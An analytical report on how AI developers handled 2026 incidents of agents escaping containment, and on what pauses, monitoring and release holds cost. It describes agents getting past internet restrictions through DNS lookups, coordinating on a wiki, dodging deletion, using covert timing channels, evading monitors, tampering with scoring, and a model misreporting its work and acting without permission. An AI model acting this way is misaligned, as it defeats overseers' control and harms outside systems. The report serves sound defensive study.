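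The figure also includes more than escapes from a sandbox. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* quotes OpenAI's explanation that some models used internet access in unintended ways or "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". Some of these agents may have been online with permission. According to Infobae, California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. The two numbers can't be compared, because one incident could lead to notices to many organisations or to none.

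Four of the notices went to Australian government bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents had used in unauthorised ways in June. One of the agents' tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and informed the agencies between 10 and 24 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives a narrower account: the only confirmed unauthorised access was to a portal for Medicare statistics, and the agents' activity on the other sites involved public information.

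Some of the other websites belong to governments and universities, partly because research agents look for authoritative sources, according to OpenAI. Some outside parties are therefore easier to predict than the victims in July were. A developer that asks an agent about spending on medicines can expect it to visit health agencies' websites, and can decide beforehand what the agent may do on them.

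An agent given permission to read websites can sometimes find a way to write to them. OpenAI's agents used a small German programming wiki to exchange information, and when a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. Abdullahi concludes in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that companies cannot treat nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary. He recommends testing whether agents can use approved tools to write or to coordinate with each other. A form that says "read-only" or "no internet access" describes what the developer intended, which may differ from what the run can reach.

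Working out what a run could reach after something has gone wrong is expensive. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of records to search, and Zahn reports that it is using about 7,000 AI chips for this at over half a million dollars a day. With better records of what each run could reach, investigators could have seen which runs had a way out and where to look first. OpenAI would still have had to search to find out what its agents actually did. In early October the company still expected to send more notices, although it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

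### Stopping too little or too much

On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the whole model family, but on 29 July the company found another checkpoint, or saved copy of a model, still running. OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain the oversight, who was using the checkpoint or for what. It describes the checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why staff missed it, since a search that starts with the busiest copies would probably reach it last.

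If responders have an incomplete list of the jobs using a suspect model, they must stop either too few jobs or too many. Suppose 400 jobs are running when an alarm goes off, and 12 of them use copies of the model. With a complete list, responders can stop just those 12. If the list has only nine of them, responders can stop those nine and leave three running, or stop all 400, including 388 harmless jobs. They may not realise they face this choice, because nothing in the list shows that three jobs are missing.

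In July, OpenAI made both mistakes, missing a checkpoint and also cutting off a lot of research that had nothing to do with the attack. On 20 July it blocked the research environment's access to the package service, which it later removed altogether, and at first it denied all outgoing network access from research jobs. OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls slowed research. The broad cut was probably still right, since agents had gained administrator control over a whole cluster of machines and nobody could quickly show which jobs were safe. If OpenAI had isolated its runs better from each other, it could have left more of them connected.

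Not knowing what a run can reach may also make people slower to act. An engineer who knows that an alarm concerns one test, and that nothing else depends on that test, can stop it immediately. If the only available switch would halt hundreds of colleagues' jobs, they will want much stronger evidence before using it.

### What to write down

A useful record can fit on one page. For run A, it might look like this:

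| Entry | Run A |
|---|---|
| Model copies and derivatives | The model in training; three saved checkpoints; one smaller model trained on its answers |
| Credentials | One for the package server, shared with B and C |
| Shared services | Package server, log store |
| Network paths | No direct internet access; indirect access through the package server |
| Data | Reads the training tasks; can change files on the package server |
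| Outside parties | Public software sites that the package server contacts |
| Dependent work | Run D, which needs tonight's checkpoint |
| Owner | A named engineer, and a deputy for nights and holidays |
| Last tested | The date when staff last tried to get out of the run's sandbox, and the date when they last shut it down |

Derivatives, meaning models developed from another model, are easy to forget because some of them share no files with the original. For example, a developer may train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the smaller one may inherit its flaws along with its useful skills. A search for copies of the original would not find the smaller model, so someone has to record the relationship when the training happens.

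The run's owner should be able to explain what the run is for and what losing it would delay. A responder should be able to stop the run without waiting for the owner to wake up.

The last entry affects how far a responder can trust the others. A record that nobody has tested describes only what the developer believes about the run. If someone tried last week to get from A to the internet and failed, that is some evidence that the route is closed, although a more capable agent might still find a way.

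### The case against keeping records

Records go out of date. OpenAI warns in its technical report that production environments change rapidly and that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap. OpenAI researchers often altered internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of every change, according to sources cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian report relaying Reuters.

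Even slow change soon makes a detailed record unreliable. Suppose that run A's reach depends on 20 connections, and that each has a 1% chance of changing in any week, independently of the rest. The chance that none has changed is

after 1 week: 0.99^20 ≈ 82%

after 12 weeks: 0.99^240 ≈ 9%.

A record that staff check every three months would therefore usually contain a mistake. A wrong record can be worse than none, because a responder who reads "no internet access" may stop looking for a route to the internet.

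Writing records also takes time. At ten minutes per record, a developer that starts 10,000 runs a day would need about 1,670 staff hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. Many of those people would presumably copy the previous record and change only the name.

A complete record would also help an intruder. Mediafax reports that OpenAI staff had already warned that too many people could read the company's internal documentation, and that this concern grew as agents became able to search large amounts of material quickly. OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, and that its shared code store contains neither all its critical information nor its models' weights. An AI developer also has to consider that the intruder may be one of its own runs, and a list of every route would be especially useful to an agent looking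 for a way out.

Software can build much of the records automatically. OpenAI's Control Room already registers jobs as they start, so staff don't have to compile a list of them. Other programs can list network connections and search storage for model files. Since many runs use the same few environments, staff can describe each environment once and write only the entries that software is unlikely to capture, such as who is waiting for the results.

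Automatic records also have gaps. A list based on traffic shows the routes that runs have used but not the other routes open to them, and it could easily miss a checkpoint that produces little traffic. Agents might also hide some of their activity. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

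The risk of theft is a good reason to limit what the record contains and where it is kept. It can identify a credential without including the password, and the developer can store it on a system that no run can reach. But keeping it from responders would be a mistake. The people trying to stop the agents in July needed such a record, and the agents managed without one by probing the network for routes and sharing them on the message board.

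A developer can also shorten the record by reducing what each run can reach. In the example, it could give run A its own package server, preloaded with the necessary software and disconnected from the internet. This would remove the internet, runs B and C and the code repository from A's indirect list. Since July, OpenAI has started using technical controls to deny high-risk runs direct and indirect internet access, apart from a controlled service that supplies web content for specific tasks. It has also put two independent layers of network isolation around these runs and is restricting or replacing the shared services they use.

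Such limits are the best of the responses, because a record can't omit a route that doesn't exist. But they work only if they are configured correctly. In September, after OpenAI had announced these changes, a configuration error gave a model limited internet access. During the pause that followed, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Neither a careful engineer nor an automatic inventory would have listed routes through those flaws.

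Break-out tests examine what a run could affect. A developer also needs shutdown drills to find out what a stop would break. In a drill, staff choose a family of models, order every copy shut down, and measure how long the last one takes to stop. They then search for copies still running and check which other jobs have failed. If OpenAI had run a drill like this in the spring, it might have learned how to find a low-traffic checkpoint before it had to do so in an emergency.

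Google has used planned shutdowns for a similar purpose. Many of its systems rely on Chubby, an internal service that helps them coordinate, and Chubby failed so rarely that engineers began to build systems that couldn't work without it. According to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, Chubby's operators deliberately take it down if it has had too few real failures in a quarter. This causes some disruption, but it reveals new dependencies soon after engineers create them, when the operators are ready to restore the service.

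Drills can only cover failures someone thinks to rehearse. Facebook had long run large drills before its 2021 outage, but had never simulated losing the network that connected its data centres.

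## What strict controls cost training and experiments

In July 2026, when OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It found out in the process what such a shutdown would disrupt. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, but other work had to wait for case-by-case review. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards has meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

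OpenAI has not said how much its pause in training cost. The closest estimate comes from outside experts, who thought the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That estimate leaves out the experiments researchers postponed, the work of the engineers who rebuilt their systems, and any delay to later models.

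### What researchers lose

Since July, OpenAI has removed shared services it considered vulnerable, cut back permanent access to its systems, and required a stronger sandbox for any job that runs code written by a model. A researcher whose experiment relied on one of those services must now use a replacement or wait for engineers to build one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that only authorised agents may communicate, so experiments in which agents work together probably need more preparation too.

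Agents in OpenAI's frontier training also no longer use the live internet. They still have browsers and other tools, but these load stored copies of web pages in what the company calls an "offline world". An agent can practise finding a pair of shoes on a stored copy of a shop's website, but it can't check today's price, and it can't practise buying them unless someone builds an imitation checkout. OpenAI says live access isn't necessary for training and "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluation needs it. Many of its recent models power products that browse the web and operate apps for customers, so a model may now finish training without having used the live websites it will work on.

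When an experiment requires monitoring, researchers can't start it until the monitoring covers it. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools.

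A monitor that works for tests may be unsuitable for training. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts activity into safe and suspicious, to block escape attempts during evaluations. Before using a similar classifier in reinforcement learning (RL), the company had to modify it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Anthropic kept its higher-risk RL work paused while it made this change, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

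When each job needs approval, researchers can't start it as soon as they have written it. Anthropic now reviews RL environments (tasks with their tools and scoring rules), and a faulty one must be repaired and recertified before it can enter another training run. In spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide each flagged case. Suppose researchers build 50 environments a week and reviewers can check 40. After ten weeks, 100 environments are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half weeks for review.

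A long queue gives reviewers a reason to approve cases too quickly. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic doesn't say whether workload was the cause.

Migration, the last of these controls, delays even work that has raised no suspicion. On 18 August, a "significant number" of OpenAI's workloads involving Astra were still paused because engineers had not yet moved them to environments that met the new standard. Migration can also force researchers to repeat tests. If they tested one model before the move and another after it, a difference in scores might come from the new environment.

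### What the 20% for monitoring means

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the "inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. By that estimate, monitors use about 20 hours of chip time for every 100 hours a model spends producing monitored output.

It would be a mistake to read this as 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute a month, of which 300 go to inference that it monitors. The other 700 go to pretraining, to adjusting models during RL and to work that needs no monitoring. Monitoring then adds

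0.20 × 300 = 60 units,

or 6% of the developer's 1,000. It would add 20% to the total only if the developer did nothing except monitored inference.

The researchers whose runs need monitoring notice it more. If their budget stays at 300 units and must now pay for the monitors as well, they can afford

300 / 1.2 = 250 units

of inference. Their agents can make about 17% fewer attempts at tasks, which means a smaller experiment or a longer wait for the same one.

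The 20% is OpenAI's own estimate from August, when it was still expanding the system, and the company says the cost varies substantially between workloads. The estimate also leaves out the staff who answer alarms and the work lost while they investigate. The benefit is uncertain too, because METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

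### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped frontier models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored work case by case |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for release, and said its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold |
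| 28 August | Lifted the hold on the largest run |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent got through its internet restrictions, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 1 October | Resumed RL and internal use of frontier models, with no live internet access in training |

The pauses in August had two causes, the break-in and the Astra model. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The disruption therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to the break-in, since Astra alone would have slowed some of this work.

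During the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers. In September, it said that the pause "did not halt all research". A pause in one kind of training may free chips for another, so the company probably lost much less than two weeks of research, although the teams working on the next release may have lost the full two weeks.

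OpenAI's pause on its largest run counts as a hold because the company had said what it was waiting for. It wanted first to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, meaning evidence that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. The hold ended ten days after the August announcement, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Testing on a small scale first is a sensible use of a delay, but a larger run might teach a model things that a small run can't reveal.

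The September pause began with a task in which an agent had to identify a person from biographical details, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other search engines and then tested its network access. The direct routes failed, but it found that the environment could still reach the public internet through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. It disguised its questions as address lookups and got a public chatbot to tell it the capital of France. It then sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

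Monitoring quickly caught an OpenAI agent bypassing its internet restrictions, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI then gave up training that model, even though its scoring system had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The abandoned training may be among the episode's larger losses, depending on how far it had got.

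The incident occurred on 20 September, according to OpenAI's incident report and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* supports that date, because it includes the company's later statement that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which reprints agency copy, gives the date as 2 September, probably because the zero was left out.

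The eleven days start from the incident, when OpenAI stopped one run. It later decided to pause the rest of its work on its most capable models. Condon, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates that decision to Friday 25 September, which would make the wider pause about six days long.

OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses, before resuming. After July, the company had cut most of the connections between its research environments and the outside world, but had kept some for measuring performance, recording activity and checking identities. Its red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over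 security risks*. Agents in separate sandboxes also communicated without any network, by timing how long a shared processor took to load data. If OpenAI had fixed only the DNS gap and restarted, most of these routes would presumably have stayed open.

The ban on live internet access has no comparable conditions for lifting it. OpenAI will keep the ban until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company hasn't described those improvements. A researcher whose experiment needs the live web can't tell whether to wait or redesign the experiment.

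### Anthropic's pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

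In response, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic's post refers only to the higher-risk environments. By 31 August, the outside and internal evaluations and most RL had resumed. Some environments were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting an improved classifier.

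While the outside evaluations were paused, nobody independent was checking the cyber abilities of the models Anthropic was preparing to release. Anthropic's own staff could test the models again once their sandboxes were ready, but more internal testing could not replace an independent check.

The largest reassignment of staff came before these incidents. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or RL to safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two months on this, the effort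 took 25 engineer-years, not counting the researchers' time.

Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Researchers could not add new tasks, but the company used the time to check the old ones and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as being broken or allowing cheating. Broken tasks waste computing power, and tasks that reward cheating can teach a model to cheat, so the checks improved training and partly made up for the month without new tasks.

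A pause sets training back less when a developer catches the problem early. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. The company went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, fixed the environments and continued, losing three days of training. If it had noticed the habits a month later, it would have had to choose between discarding a month's work and trying to train them away.

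Anthropic, which later postponed the pretraining of new frontier models to January 2027, chose all these measures itself, and OpenAI chose its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that developers need predictable, verifiable ways of slowing down instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. Predictable checkpoints would also help researchers, who can plan around them more easily than around a sudden halt.

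### When safety tests need safeguards off

These controls obstruct some safety work. When testers measure a model's dangerous abilities, they switch off some of its safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They had done this for the models in Anthropic's incidents. Cybersecurity tests also favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. A model in such a test is therefore especially likely to find any hole in its sandbox.

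A sealed test can't fully show how a model behaves on the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took its unauthorised actions. Without that access, the model could not have taken them, and the institute might not have learned that it would. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to use a stronger sandbox with no internet access by default. It still allows some tests with internet access, and says it will work with testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

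A sandbox that fails can be worse than an openly connected one, because the model may act on the false assumption that it is isolated. In tests by Irregular, an outside testing firm, the instructions wrongly stated that models had no internet access. OpenAI reports that one invented target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a similar false statement contributed to its own incidents. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a prohibition still applies if the sandbox leaks.

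Removing internet access can also make a task impossible. Anthropic asks testers to confirm in advance that every task can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. In September, OpenAI's agent started looking for a way out of its environment after its searches of the stored web failed. Nobody knows whether a better archive would have kept it inside. Still, a developer that moves old tasks offline should check that agents can still solve them, which adds work to the move.

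Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation begins, ideally inside a second sandbox and under close human supervision. These precautions are reasonable because such tests have gone wrong before. But they may be hard to afford for the small outside groups that do some of the independent testing developers need.

Pauses also delay alignment research. Researchers who study why agents break rules need to run agents with tools, and OpenAI's July halt stopped those agents along with everything else. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. This partly addresses the problem, because work on making models more capable waits longest. But safety researchers still had to wait for the new environments, and OpenAI has not said how many of their workloads had moved by 18 August or how long they had been stopped.

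The hold on the largest run dealt with the conflict better. OpenAI kept smaller runs going to learn about the model's behaviour, so safety researchers gained time while the riskiest run was on hold. The September pause was broader and covered evaluation and tool use, yet OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company used its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes. Either the pause had an exception for this work or it did not cover those models. A developer that plans a pause in advance can decide which safety work should continue and prepare a secure place for it.

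Losing tests for a few weeks matters less if they wouldn't have found much, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added new ones, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or goes out of bounds. These new tests are a reason to restore evaluations early, since they are no use until someone can run them.

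Researchers can do some of this work without internet access or risk to real systems. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, then placed it in simulated incidents where a second AI model invented the response to every command. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. However, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, and Anthropic is still trying to establish whether the models in its July incidents knew they were attacking real systems.

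## How a release hold works and what the delay costs

When a developer can't tell from simulations how a model will behave on real systems, it can keep the model away from customers until it has better evidence. A release hold like this usually disrupts less research than a pause in training, but it postpones income from a model the developer has already paid to build. Outsiders rarely learn how long the delay was, because companies seldom publish the launch date they had planned.

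### From trigger to exit

A release hold begins with a trigger, such as a worrying test result. Staff gather evidence, and someone with authority decides whether to delay the release. During the delay, people test the model further or fix what is wrong. The hold ends when the model meets the exit condition.

Anthropic went through these steps in February 2025. Shortly before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to launch their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema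 de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg.

In that case the test results were enough to end the hold. If they had confirmed the fear, Anthropic's policy would have required stronger protections. If the company couldn't add those immediately, it would have needed a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing the launch further.

Holds differ mainly in what triggers them, and the trigger usually determines what would end them.

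| Trigger | What should end the hold | How the hold can fail | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may have reached a capability threshold | Safeguards strong enough for that level of ability | The developer overrates its safeguards | GPT-6 Astra |
| The model does badly in a test of its behaviour | A retrained model that behaves better | Retraining teaches the model to pass the test and nothing more | GPT-6.1 Astra |
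| A rule imposes a fixed waiting period | The end of the period | Nobody uses the time | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| The developer plans a delay to prepare better | The developer finishes its preparations | Outsiders can't distinguish it from an ordinary change of schedule | Anthropic's pretraining delay |

### Why OpenAI held two Astra models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

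OpenAI tightened its controls before it had proof that Astra met this definition. Waiting would have left the model under weaker protection during the weeks when OpenAI knew least about what the model could do. It took 25 days, until 1 September, for OpenAI to announce that it now believed Astra was at the Critical level. The new restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption makes a stolen copy useless without the key.

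OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The hold probably delayed the release by less than 27 days, since OpenAI would have needed some of that time to prepare the launch anyway. The model's capability did not change during the hold, so the case for releasing it depended on the safeguards around it.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, because the new model behaved worse than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, which the newsletter thezvi quotes. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive, because it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

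Restricting the model to trusted customers would not have solved this, because it would have given them false reports too. OpenAI therefore has to change the model. It hopes to put the same base model (the product of pretraining) through more RL and use it for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI loses a launch and some of the training but keeps the pretraining, and its customers still have GPT-6 Astra.

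Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That seems right, and it limits what outsiders can learn from the episode, since a company has commercial reasons to withhold a model that misreports its own work. The decision would be harder if customers would love the model but it worried the safety staff.

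### Limited release as a partial hold

A developer can also hold a model back from only some users, or hold back only some of its abilities. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access program got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to follow within days, as Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

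The release hold ended for most customers in early September, while the hold on the strongest cyber abilities continued. Releasing to one group a few days before the next gives a developer time to notice obvious faults, but is unlikely to reveal a rare failure or a method of attack that takes weeks to work out.

Users bear some of the burden of a partial hold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but if a company has connected its own software to Astra, the task stops. An agent left working overnight could stop after ten minutes, and the user might not find out until morning.

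Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stayed restricted for longer. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for the public and gave access only to selected users. An unauthorised group reached it the same day, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. Limiting access to a short list of approved users therefore reduces the number of people who can misuse a model only if the developer can enforce the list.

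Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is one of the few public estimates of what a developer lost by holding a release, and it comes from the head of the company that made the decision. The model also may not have been finished for that whole period, since Anthropic was still correcting faults in Mythos Preview's training in February.

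On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, which had stronger cyber abilities. In early July, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted American organisations working in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, as The Tech Portal reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

Partial holds make particular sense for cybersecurity because the same ability helps attackers break into systems and helps defenders find the weaknesses first. Defenders who get the model early can repair some flaws before attackers have an equally good one. But only defenders on the list get this head start. A hospital in another country may use the same vulnerable software and have to wait for someone else to fix it.

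### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 went off the market three days after its launch and stayed off for about 18 days. The US government ordered its removal but did not order everything that followed.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order restricting who may receive sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a Russian report. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

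The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify certain software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak and said it revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

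If Anthropic was right, all the product's customers lost access to it, while attackers lost very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known something it didn't disclose.

Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July, after the Department of Commerce lifted the controls. The company had left the model unchanged and added a classifier that detects requests linked to the jailbreak and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases, but that is weak evidence about jailbreaks nobody has reported yet. The Geek, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic also agreed to improve its risk detection, cooperate with the government on new releases, and report malicious activity.

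Fable 5 was already on sale, so this was a suspension rather than a release hold. It was harder on customers than a hold would have been, because they had already had three days to start relying on the model and got no warning that they would lose it. Because the government didn't specify the danger in its letter, Anthropic also had to negotiate to find out what would end the suspension.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

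On 30 November, Amodei published an essay about slowing AI development, and news reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, mentions only training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which comes from CNN, leads with releases. Both are correct, because the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, covers four separate measures:

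- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use in the meantime.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

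Some of the confusion comes from merging the first three. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes the passage about paused releases but applies the six-week delay to the release of a model that employees are already using. That delay applies to pretraining that hasn't begun. The release pause has no published end date because it depends on the classifiers.

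Amodei's passage on the release pause also gave no start date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, so either the pause began later or the company did not count those updates as new frontier models. Customers may therefore have lost little so far.

The pretraining delay has a clearer purpose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights before it began. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that the company has since moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and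 is replacing some outside software with its own. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though many of them could be trivial.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has not published a measure of satisfactory progress, so this is closer to a planned delay than to a hold with a firm exit condition.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In October, Anthropic did disclose a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. That is some evidence for the delay, because a false statement there could have brought legal trouble. But the filing doesn't rule out a possibility raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, that Anthropic had recently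 finished pretraining other models and could have spent those weeks on the later stages of their training anyway.

### What a 14-day wait slows down

The 14-day wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same. Anthropic exempts work on safety, alignment and security from the wait. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry and says Anthropic may lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

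A fixed wait starts without anyone having to raise an alarm or win an argument, but it also ends on schedule, regardless of what anyone has learned during it.

It slows research by less than its length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would let them do 20% more work each day. Over 14 days they do 14 days' worth of work instead of

14 × 1.2 = 16.8,

so the wait costs them 2.8 days' work. A 90-day wait would cost 18. If the new model instead doubled their output, even the 14-day wait would cost 14 days' work. The rule therefore has little effect while models contribute little to research, and a larger effect as self-improvement becomes a more serious possibility.

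The exemption for safety research is harder to apply than the 14-day period. For example, a tool that finds faults in training tasks makes models safer, but it may also make training more efficient. Anthropic currently decides whether such work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei has not said whether anyone will check which jobs used the new model during the 14 days. Letting an outside evaluator inspect a log of those jobs would answer much of that objection.

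### What a safety case can show

A safety case requires the developer to explain why going ahead is reasonable, whereas a fixed wait only requires letting time pass. OpenAI's September proposal would require a safety case, or at least a looser version of one, before a frontier RL run continues.

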